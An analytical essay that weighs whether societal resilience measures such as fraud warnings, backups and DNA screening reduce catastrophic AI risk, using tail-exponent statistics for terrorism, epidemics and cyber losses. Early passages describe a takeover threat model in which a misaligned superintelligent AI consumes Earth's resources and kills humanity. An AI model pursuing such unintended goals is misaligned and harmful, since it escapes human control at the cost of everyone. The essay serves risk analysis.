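# Does Societal Resilience Reduce Catastrophic AI Risk, or Only Moderate Harms?

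## The claim that resilience stops short of catastrophe

Societal resilience is the capacity of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harms. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers what a society can do about these harms without changing AI systems or limiting their spread, such as issuing fraud warnings, installing backup power in hospitals, stockpiling vaccines and practising how to restart a power grid. Interest in resilience has grown as gaps have appeared in efforts to make AI systems themselves safe. In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for AI safety with more than 100 contributors, made societal resilience a fourth pillar of the field beside risk assessment, safe development and control. Critics accept that resilience reduces the damage from frequent, limited harms, but they think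 it leaves the rare disasters that could kill much or all of humanity about as likely as before.

Fraud is a case where resilience works reasonably well. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center logged 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint and made up about 4% of all cybercrime losses reported to the center that year. The true toll is probably far higher, and SecureWorld's *AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the figure a floor. Still, a large economy can bear losses on this scale, and its institutions can respond. Since 2024 the FBI has run a program to find and warn people while cryptocurrency swindlers are still defrauding them. It has reached more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by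 more than $500 million. The fraud continues, but police, banks and the public can learn from each round of it.

A takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would be a different kind of event. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a smarter-than-human AI that consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end and wipes out humanity in the process. They think this is the most likely result of rushing to build such a system. Nobody would remain to compensate victims, repair the damage or do better next time. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal who runs a nonprofit on AI risk, writes in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that "all other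 efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct".

### What counts as resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of adaptation that most of this debate can use. It divides the path from an AI system to its damage into five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users (diffusion), someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and wider impacts follow from that. A company can act on the first two steps by declining to build a dangerous system, training it to refuse harmful requests, or releasing it in stages. Adaptation is anything that reduces the expected damage at the last three steps, with capabilities and their diffusion held fixed.

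Each of those three steps has its own kind of measure: avoidance, defence and remedy. One example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to particular people.

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or more costly. A company can keep its staff's contact details out of reach, and a state can prosecute offenders visibly enough to deter others.
- **Defence** assumes that the emails go out anyway. Companies train their staff, filter their mail and let only a few employees open the most sensitive files.
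- **Remedy** assumes that the criminal gets in. Bernardi and colleagues suggest planting false documents on the server to mislead whoever buys the stolen ones. Jamie Bernardi's plainer account, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adds insurance or compensation for victims.

Bernardi and colleagues reserve "resilience" for the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. Other writers also use it for the responses themselves.

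Bernardi and colleagues favour car safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. But car safety is an easy case for adaptation, because people die on the roads a few at a time, year after year, and a country gets thousands of chances to find out what helps. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some AI risks may bring permanent damage if a pathway to harm goes unchecked even temporarily, in which case a society that adapts by trial and error may not get another chance.

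The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts resilience measures into four types. Resistance lowers the likelihood or severity of a shock beforehand, absorption keeps critical functions running during it, recovery restores normal function, and adaptation makes the next shock less damaging. In a biological attack, early detection networks and quarantines help a society absorb the shock, while stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics help it recover.

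They describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Protocols for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not, and there is little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI risks in particular. The examples they list draw on precedents from before AI. Funding is also small. The UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in seed grants for safeguarding societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. Both sides are therefore often arguing about what resilience could do if it were funded.

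There is also some disagreement about what a resilient society is trying to preserve. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) distinguishes coping, which keeps an existing system's structure and identity intact, from transformation, which changes the system. Compensating fraud victims is an example of coping, while rebuilding a country's networks around AI-run cyber defence is closer to transformation. Transformative measures seem more likely to affect extreme events.

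### Where resilience shades into prevention

Prevention acts on the AI itself. It aims to keep anyone from building or releasing a dangerous system, or to make sure that the system is not misaligned. Nonproliferation is the form of prevention that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Technical safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its inputs and outputs, also count as prevention. A rough test for telling resilience from prevention is whether a measure still works when the threat comes from somebody else's model, one without safeguards. A vaccine stockpile works just as well in that case and so counts as resilience, while one company's refusal filter does nothing.

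DNA synthesis screening is the standard example of a measure that could count as either prevention or resilience. Under screening, commercial suppliers of custom DNA check each laboratory's order for dangerous sequences before making it. This resembles prevention because no attack takes place if screening works, but it doesn't change any AI model. Bernardi and colleagues count limits on access to key resources as avoidance, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues list screening under "resist". The Singapore Consensus puts it under resilience. So do Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who favour resilience over nonproliferation, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

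Other items are harder to classify as resilience. Bernardi and colleagues' defences against loss of control include heavy investment in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human wishes. By the rough test above, this is prevention. The *International AI Safety Report* counts third-party audits before deployment as a resistance measure, which is similarly doubtful.

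Whether the critics are right depends heavily on what counts as resilience. If it means only absorbing harm and recovering from it, they are close to right by definition, because nobody recovers from extinction. If it also includes screening that can stop an engineered pandemic before the first infection, their claim is empirical and might be false.

### Harms by size

A harm distribution describes how likely harms of each size are over a given period, such as the harms AI might cause in the next ten years. The small end includes incidents such as an AI agent deleting a company's code. The moderate middle covers serious, recurrent but bounded harms, such as large frauds, cyberattacks or local outbreaks of disease. The tail covers the rare, most severe harms, where a single event might kill hundreds of millions of people. The extinction tail is the last part of it, in which no humans survive.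 The borders between these regions are not sharp, except at extinction.

The term "moderate harms" can mislead, because such harms can be serious and can accumulate. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, deliberately covers the futures between abundance and extinction. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", the failures that complex and tightly connected systems produce however carefully people run them. He expects damaging AI incidents to become a permanent feature of the environment, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. Each would fall well short of a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel out the benefits of AI. Even in his worst scenario, a "firestorm" of incidents spreading across borders, humanity survives.

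Analysts compare regions of the distribution by expected harm, which they calculate by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. Critics care about this measure because a rare catastrophe can account for most of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a decade AI is nearly certain to cause 10,000 deaths through crime and accidents, and that there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people. The ordinary harms add 10,000 expected deaths and the catastrophe adds a million, so about 99% of the expected harm comes from an event that will most likely never happen. A resilience programme that halved the ordinary deaths would be a major policy success, but it would lower total expected deaths by only about half of one percent.

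### The argument in premises

Critics tend to make their case in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Most of the expected harm from AI lies in the tail.
2. Resilience measures reduce bounded harms.
3. The same measures barely change the probability of extreme harms.
4. So resilience leaves most of the expected harm in place.

Someone can accept Premise 1 and still think catastrophe unlikely. In the example above, a 0.1% chance was enough. People who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent will put an even larger share of the expected harm in the tail. The actual share depends on how fast the probability of a harm falls as its size grows. The Pareto formula, a standard model of such distributions, expresses this in a single number.

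Premise 2 has been tested so little that it is less secure than it looks, though it sounds like an opening concession and hardly anyone disputes it. The FBI's warnings to fraud victims are evidence for it in one area, but for many other measures the only support is analogy.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which depends heavily on what "barely" means. If the resilience programme in the invented example also lowered the probability of the catastrophe by a hundredth, from 0.1% to 0.099%, the change would be too small to detect. But it would prevent 10,000 expected deaths, twice as many as the programme prevents by halving the ordinary ones. The conclusion in step 4 would still be true, since about 98.5% of the expected harm would remain, but most of the programme's benefit would come from its effect on the tail. Premise 1 therefore supports both sides, because when more of the harm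 lies in the tail, the effects of resilience elsewhere matter less and even a slight effect on the tail matters more.

Premise 3 could also be true of some threats and false of others. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out that resilience is always resilience to a given threat. For example, stockpiles and quarantines might help a lot against an engineered pandemic but not at all against a hostile superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).

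The critics' claim has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that resilience does not reduce catastrophic risk at all. A single measure that made some extreme event slightly less likely would refute it. The weak version is that resilience reduces catastrophic risk less than prevention does for the same money or effort. This is much harder to refute, and also harder to establish, because it depends on how well prevention would work. A ban on more powerful AI would presumably reduce the risk more than any amount of resilience if every major country obeyed it, but would achieve little if governments never agreed on it. Limits on who can obtain a capability may only delay its spread, since open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, according to the Singapore Consensus.

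Krueger makes this argument but doesn't endorse its strong version. He thinks extinction could be more likely than not and wants an international ban, but he grants that other mitigations may reduce the risk, though "not to an acceptable level". Yudkowsky and Soares make the starkest case for premise 1. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls their book's central thesis unproven, partly because it is unsettled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That is a fair objection to their confidence, but it weakens premise 1 less, because the premise can hold even if the probability is small.

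In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. They reject premise 3 for the misuse of AI, and they also reject the picture of uncontrollable superintelligence that usually underlies premise 1. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, opposes premise 3 by proposing to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) disputes premise 3 even for loss of control over AI, the scenario the critics rely on. He argues that hardened infrastructure can make recovery extremely costly rather than impossible. Jackson does not need to dispute any of the premises, because his case for resilience rests only on moderate harms.

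## How much of the harm lies in the most extreme events

The Pareto formula offers a way to test premise 1, which puts most of the expected harm from AI in the tail. It gives the probability that a harm exceeds size x as

P(harm > x) = x^(−a), for x of at least 1.

Here x measures harm in multiples of the smallest event under study, and a is the tail exponent. An event ten times as large is a hundred times as rare when a is 2 but only ten times as rare when a is 1, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail.

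The worst fraction p of events are those larger than p^(−1/a), since events exceed that size with probability p. Dividing the harm from these events by the total gives their share of all harm, p^(1 − 1/a). The worst 1% of events therefore cause about 66% of all harm when a is 1.1, 22% when a is 1.5 and 10% when a is 2. In an exponential distribution, a standard thin-tailed model, they cause under 6%. An analyst who mistook an exponent of 1.1 for one of 1.5 would underestimate the share of harm from the worst 1% by a factor of three.

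The share formula stops working at an exponent of 1 or below because the mean harm is infinite. If events are grouped by powers of ten in size, each group is 10^a times as rare as the one below it, where a is the exponent, but its events are ten times as large, so it adds 10^(1−a) times as much to the mean. With an exponent of 1.5, each group adds about a third as much as the previous one, so the total is finite. With an exponent of 1, every group adds the same amount, and with 0.7 each adds twice as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. An average of past events therefore never becomes reliable, because a new record eventually pushes it up.

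No event can kill more people than are alive, so the mean number of deaths is finite, but the most extreme events can still account for most of it. Suppose that epidemics start at 1,000 deaths, follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.7, and are capped at 8 billion deaths. The mean is then about 390,000 deaths. The worst 1% of epidemics cause 96% of the expected deaths, and the one in 68,000 that kills everybody causes 30%. Lowering the cap to 800 million would halve the mean. Most of the mean therefore comes from epidemics of a size that nobody has ever observed.

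### Measured tails in other hazards

Researchers have estimated tail exponents for several hazards that AI could make worse, and terrorism has the lightest tail among them. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) used a database of more than 28,000 attacks between 1968 and June 2006, about 9,100 of them deadly. They estimated the exponent by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the recorded deaths most probable, and then tested how well the fitted curve matched the data. The 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths followed a power law, or Pareto tail. Clauset and colleagues report an exponent of 2.38 for the probability density, which is always one higher than a, so a is 1.38. They could reject the usual alternative, the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve.

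The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all the deaths in the database, but it lies on the same power-law curve as the smaller attacks. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) reports that the power law holds when attacks are separated by weapon or by the target country's level of development, but not when they are separated by region or tactic. The worldwide curve may therefore partly result from mixing different kinds of attack.

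With an exponent of 1.38, the worst 1% of the attacks on the curve cause about 28% of the deaths. But this worst 1% starts at roughly 340 deaths, which is still in the moderate range. If we extend the curve far beyond the data, attacks that kill more than a million people happen about once in 400,000 years and contribute between 1% and 2% of expected deaths. A heavy tail is therefore not enough for premise 1, which requires most of the harm to come from global catastrophes. The old curve may be a poor guide to terrorists with AI help, since the worry is that AI would give small groups weapons that they did not have between 1968 and 2006.

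Pandemics come much closer to satisfying premise 1. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the average one 4.9 million. A curve fitted directly to these numbers would allow an epidemic to kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescaled the death counts so that the world population corresponded to infinity, then fitted a Pareto-type curve to the third of epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. The exponent was about 0.62. Converted back to the original scale, the fit implies a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, against 13.9 million in the historical record. They call the higher figure a "shadow mean" because it includes epidemics worse than any so far.

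The exponent was estimated from only about 25 epidemics. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from about 0.4 to about 1.7, so even by this estimate the mean might be finite before the cap is applied. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution, whose mean is always finite, fits the same 72 epidemics just as well. The power law was a viable alternative to the log-normal only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths. The exponent also kept rising as Corral raised the cut-off, as expected if the data are log-normal but not if they follow a power law.

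This is a strong objection to the claim of an infinite mean, but it weakens premise 1 much less. Under Corral's fitted log-normal, with deaths capped at 8 billion, the worst 1% of epidemics still cause nearly 80% of the expected deaths. The two sides disagree about the mathematical form of the tail, but most of the harm is in the tail under either form.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) found a similar exponent, 0.71, in different data. It compiled 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and measured intensity as the fraction of the world population killed per year, although only 182 of the epidemics had usable death counts. It left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. The curve therefore describes epidemics that ran their course without modern medicine, which is a reason to be careful in applying it to a society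 that has vaccines and could have more.

Marani and colleagues also found that the shape of the curve stayed much the same over the centuries, while the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. The expected recurrence time of an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu was 91 years around 1918 and is about 400 years today. In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues extended the curve to a pandemic that kills most of the world's population and put its recurrence time at under 12,000 years. Such a pandemic would be about ninety times as intense as the Spanish flu, the most intense event in their data, so I would treat the figure as an illustration of what the curve implies, not as a forecast.

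Taleb, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), explains how contagion can produce such tails even when the growth itself shows no extreme behaviour. An epidemic multiplies, so its final size depends exponentially on how long and how fast it grows. Suppose the logarithm of the final size has a thin-tailed exponential distribution with rate a. The probability that the size exceeds x is then e^(−a ln x), which equals x^(−a), the Pareto formula. The same arithmetic would apply to anything that copies itself, including malware.

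Cyber losses do seem to have similar exponents. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, studied 956 thefts or leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008, most of them in the United States, and counted the identities lost in each. Above about 70,000 identities, the exponent was 0.7 ± 0.1. It stayed the same while the number of events grew rapidly and then levelled off, and it did not differ detectably between companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. With an exponent this low, the total loss over twice as long a period is typically more than two and a half times as large, even if the number of events per year stays constant, because a longer period gives more chances for a giant event.

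In the newest study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. They ranked the events by number of victims, as a stand-in for economic loss, and got an exponent of 0.74. Extending the curve, they estimated that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data, the breach of the file-transfer software MOVEit, would happen once in 206 years on average and cost around $200 billion. But when they repeated the calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, the estimated interval had a standard deviation of 621 years, so the estimate is little more than a guess.

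Here too, the log-normal is a plausible alternative. It fitted slightly better than the power law in Henderson and colleagues' tests, though not significantly, and they kept the power law because they wanted a worst-case bound. Other modellers choose the log-normal for convenience. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), for example, uses it for cyber losses while acknowledging that it understates the extreme tail. Human reactions may also make extreme harm less likely in practice. As word of the NotPetya attack spread, companies that it had not reached switched off their computers by hand.

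| Hazard | Study | Unit of harm | Exponent a | How much rarer a tenfold larger event is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorist attacks | Clauset and colleagues | Deaths | 1.38 | 24 times |
| Epidemics | Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths | 0.62 | 4 times |
| Epidemics | Marani and colleagues | Deaths per year, relative to world population | 0.71 | 5 times |
| Personal data losses | Maillart and Sornette | Identities lost | 0.7 | 5 times |
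| Cyber events with several victims | Henderson and colleagues | Insured organisations hit | 0.74 | 5.5 times |

The cyber exponents are about as low as those for epidemics, but they describe stolen records and insurance claims, which can be heavy-tailed even if few people die. On the historical evidence, premise 1 looks plausible if AI mainly makes engineered pandemics easier, but doubtful if it mainly increases fraud and conventional attacks. There is no historical data on takeovers by misaligned AI.

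### The record of AI incidents

No one seems to have published a tail exponent for AI harms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, is the obvious place to look for one. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) comes closest to measuring a tail. It applies versions of the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to incident data from MIT. Harm was most concentrated in the environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related categories. This result describes how unequal the recorded harms are, but not how bad an unrecorded one could be.

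The records have gaps. The AI Incident Database relies on news coverage, and its editor, Daniel Atherton, told Time that reporting captures a fraction of the harm people experience. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also draws on news reports, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reclassifies entries from the AI Incident Database, so neither offers an independent check. The date an entry was added also may not show when the incident happened. Atherton (2026) describes a batch of 148 entries added between May and July 2026. Some came from older reporting, and many clustered around subjects the editors had been researching, such as a set of cases from Kosovo.

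According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a harm enters an incident database only if someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report. A chatbot's shocking remark that goes viral easily meets all five conditions. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may meet none, even if it harms far more people. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes the same bias towards large, English-speaking AI companies. Trends are also hard to interpret, because public attention increases reporting while routine use makes each incident less newsworthy. The second effect is probably larger, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026).

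Better reporting would fix some of this, but it would not supply the missing part of the curve, because the databases contain no global catastrophe. That absence is weak evidence that catastrophes are unlikely. If AI catastrophes happened at random, averaging three every four years, a given four-year period would still have a 5% chance of containing none. A few years of widespread AI use without a catastrophe can therefore rule out only very high rates, far above those that most people worried about catastrophe have in mind.

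### Two models of AI catastrophe

Without data, some researchers have turned to theory. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) asks when sudden jumps in an AI system's behaviour would produce a heavy-tailed distribution of losses. The model has a control parameter that fluctuates at random. This parameter might represent computing power, the system's autonomy or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. While it is below a critical threshold, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. When it crosses the threshold, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant new state, causing a loss that grows as a power of the distance jumped.

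Perrier concludes that the losses then have a Pareto-like tail. This follows mathematically only under further conditions, which can be met in two ways.

- **The jump is unbounded at the threshold.** Suppose that the size of the jump goes to infinity as the parameter approaches the threshold from above, in proportion to (distance past the threshold)^(−m), and that the loss is the jump raised to the power q. A loss above y then requires the parameter to land within a window of width proportional to y^(−1/(mq)). If the parameter is about equally likely to land anywhere near the threshold, the probability of such a loss shrinks in the same proportion, which gives a Pareto tail with exponent 1/(mq). With m = 1/2 and q = 2, the exponent is exactly 1 and the mean is infinite.
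- **The parameter itself has a heavy tail.** In Perrier's own working example, the jump starts small and grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. Large losses then require the parameter to go far beyond the threshold. They have a Pareto tail if the parameter has one, and a thin tail if the parameter follows, say, a bell curve.

Perrier's theorem conflates these cases. It assumes that the distance past the threshold shrinks as losses grow, but then uses a formula in which that distance increases. A threshold alone is thus not enough to produce a heavy tail, and using the model to support premise 1 requires a separate argument for an unbounded jump or a heavy-tailed parameter. Perrier offers no data on either. If the model were right, though, the natural response would be prevention, by monitoring the parameter and keeping it well below the threshold.

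Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. It writes the total loss up to time t as

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate, so the expected loss per year is that rate multiplied by the mean loss per catastrophe. For hurricanes, an insurer can estimate both from records. Carpenter and colleagues argue that for AI, nobody can even list the events whose rates and losses would need estimating.

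They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet observed, and those that nobody has imagined. To move events from the third class to the second, they propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. A US terrorism insurance programme already does something like this. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that has never happened, a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

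The model also gives a formula for the error of an analyst who relies on past events alone. If the analyst notices an imagined risk with probability π, the estimate falls short on average by (1 − π) times the risk's rate times its mean loss, summed over all such risks. In an invented example, a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and a cost of $400 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of noticing it would count $0.5 billion on average and miss $1.5 billion. The largest errors come from risks that are both costly and easy to overlook.

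This supports premise 1 in direction but not in size. The formula measures error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true value, so it is only as good as their guesses. It also assumes a finite mean loss, which is in doubt at exponents of 1 or below unless harm is capped. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real catastrophes may cluster or trigger one another, and that a misaligned AI might deliberately choose a kind of harm nobody has imagined. Speculation can also lead to overestimates, which is one reason they keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters.

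Expert surveys are a rougher way to get such numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 for a list of AI risks. Their average estimate under business as usual was 21.5% for one risk and 12.8% for another. These figures are high for such a short period, but they are opinions, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject such probabilities as a basis for policy.

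### Whether large systems make extremes negligible

Another objection to premise 1 is that in large systems the probability of an extreme outcome tends towards either 0 or 1, so we should not expect a small but persistent chance of catastrophe. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, gives coin flips as the simplest case. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. Similarly, as one adds connections to a large random network, the chance that some route visits every point exactly once rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within a narrow range.

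The essay correctly rejects the intuition that if a disaster has a precedent, there is at least a 1% chance of an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude larger. Under the Pareto formula with the terrorism exponent, an event a thousand times as large is nearly 14,000 times as rare. But premise 1 doesn't require the chance to be at least 1%.

The coin example also depends on the coins being independent. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a forger made all of them with two heads, the probability of all heads never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many coins there are. Failures in large technological systems often share a cause in this way. In 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many organisations at once, and the MOVEit breach spread through software that many organisations used. Maillart and Sornette found that extreme data losses did not average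 out in larger organisations. An organisation with ten times as many employees had worst-case losses about twenty times as large.

The network example is harder to dismiss, because it does not rely on independence in the same way and because AI risk may well involve thresholds. But it implies a low probability of catastrophe only for somebody who knows that the world is on the safe side of the threshold. Somebody who is 95% sure of that should still put the chance of catastrophe at around 5%. The essay compares a version of this reply to Pascal's wager, on the grounds that its supporters never provide evidence for it. It is fair to ask for evidence, but the claim that the world is on the safe side needs evidence too. For this, the essay cites earlier industrial and scientific revolutions, all of which ran into diminishing returns before producing anything like superintelligence.

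## What different resilience measures do to a distribution of harm

According to Premise 3, measures that reduce bounded harms barely change the probability of extreme ones. Whether this is true depends on how a measure changes the distribution of harm, and "resilience" covers measures that change it in quite different ways. Following a 1972 paper by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, economists usually distinguish "self-protection", which lowers the probability of a loss, from "self-insurance", which lowers its size if it happens. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, applies the distinction to cyber risk. Firewalls, access controls and phishing training are self-protection, while backups, incident response and plans for staying in business are self-insurance.

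Two categories, self-protection and self-insurance, are enough in Chong's model because the loss there has only one possible size, but a heavy-tailed distribution needs more because some ways of reducing losses hardly affect the largest ones. In the compound Poisson model that Carpenter and colleagues use, self-protection lowers N, the number of events, and self-insurance changes Z, the loss from each event. A society can change Z by scaling every loss down, absorbing the first part of each loss, making large losses disproportionately rare, or setting a maximum loss.

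### Five operations on one curve

Suppose that one harmful event happens every year and that its size follows the Pareto formula with an exponent of 1.5:

P(harm > x) = x^(−1.5).

This curve is illustrative and does not estimate anything about AI. Harm exceeds 10 units about once in 32 years and 1,000 units about once in 31,600 years. The mean harm is 3 units a year. The table compares how five operations affect these numbers.

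| Operation | Example | Fall in probability of exceeding 10 | Fall in probability of exceeding 1,000 | Fall in mean harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the number of events | Patching software | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Halve every loss | Recoverable backups | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| Absorb the first 10 units of each loss | Backup power in hospitals | 65% | 1.5% | 79% |
| Raise the exponent from 1.5 to 2 | Cleaner indoor air | 68% | 97% | 33% |
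| Cap every loss at 500 | Physically separated networks | 0% | 100% | 3% |

Patching repairs software flaws that attackers could otherwise use. If it prevents half of attacks of every size, it halves the probability of harm at every size, including in the tail. Premise 3 is therefore false for such a measure.

If backups halve every loss, harm ends up above x only if it would otherwise have been above 2x. The probability of that is (2x)^(−1.5), or about 0.35 × x^(−1.5), so the chance of exceeding any high level falls by 65%. Halving the number of events cuts that chance by only 50%, although both measures halve the mean. Halving losses helps less as the tail gets heavier, and when the exponent is below 1, it reduces the chance of extreme harm less than halving the number of events does. With an exponent of 0.7, close to the estimates for epidemics and data breaches, halving every loss cuts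 the probability of exceeding a high level by only 38%, while halving the number of events still cuts it by 50%.

Absorption best fits the critics' description. A hospital with three days of generator fuel gets through a two-day blackout unharmed, but in a three-month blackout the fuel makes little difference. In the formula, a harm must now start above x + 10 to end above x, which has probability (x + 10)^(−1.5). This is a large change at x = 10, where the harm must start above 20. At x = 1,000 the change is small, because harms above 1,010 are only 1.5% rarer than harms above 1,000. Financial reserves work the same way. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025) lists a dedicated contingency reserve among the ways to limit the severity of a loss, but a reserve of fixed size covers a smaller share of the loss as the loss grows.

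Cleaner indoor air could raise the exponent. Epidemics grow by multiplying, so slowing their growth shrinks large outbreaks by a greater factor than small ones. Raising the exponent by 0.5 multiplies the probability of exceeding x by x^(−0.5), whatever the exponent was before. That factor is about 0.32 when x is 10, 0.03 when x is 1,000 and 0.001 when x is a million. An increase of only 0.05 would still halve the probability of exceeding a million, but it would lower the probability of exceeding 10 by just 11%, which would be hard to notice. So small an increase would also be nearly impossible to confirm from data, because Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of the exponent for epidemics is uncertain by several tenths in either direction.

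A cap on harm rules out losses above it and leaves smaller losses unchanged. If an attack can spread only within one network, and no network controls more than 500 units' worth of equipment, no single attack can do more than 500 units of harm. But physical separation can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet malware reached computers with no internet connection and damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. If attacks get past a barrier one time in twenty, the probability of harm exceeding 1,000 units still falls by 95%. Beyond the barrier, however, the curve has the same exponent as before, so losses no longer have an upper limit.

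The last column of the table gives another reason to doubt the critics' argument. Absorbing the first 10 units of harm barely changes the far tail, yet it removes 79% of the expected harm, more than any other operation in the table. With an exponent of 1.5, harms above 1,000 make up only about 3% of the total, so a measure can miss them and still prevent most of the expected harm. Absorption does much less when the tail is heavier. On the epidemic curve with an exponent of 0.7, which runs from 1,000 to 8 billion deaths, preventing the first 10,000 deaths of every epidemic would lower the expected number of deaths by about 1%. The critics' argument works when the tail is very heavy and the measure only absorbs harm, but not when just one of these conditions holds.

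### What studies of cyber defences have measured

Cybersecurity has the most data on whether real measures behave like these operations, because insurers can compare their customers' defences with their claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies of this kind, 11 of them from industry. The two most consistent predictors of fewer incidents were exposing less of the network to outsiders and patching quickly. In one insurer's data, customers with a single unpatched critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim. In a survey of Israeli firms, six basic controls, including updates and two-factor authentication, were associated with a fall in the share of firms attacked from 80% to 42%.

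In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance group Marsh McLennan matched claims to questionnaires in which customers described their own defences. According to Computer Weekly, firms that patched high-severity flaws were 2.19 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, and firms that used automated hardening, which switches off risky settings and unneeded services, were 5.58 times less likely. These are correlations, and Marsh analysed each control separately, so careful firms may have had fewer incidents for other reasons.

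Taken at face value, the effect of patching is to cut the number of events by slightly more than half. But such a cut protects the tail only if the prevented events are a fair sample of all sizes, and counts of claims can't show that. On the baseline curve, half of all events are smaller than 1.6. A barrier that stopped only those events would also halve the count, but it wouldn't change the probability of exceeding 10 or 1,000. Chong classifies a flood barrier as self-protection, but it works in a similar way, stopping floods lower than its top and doing little about the others.

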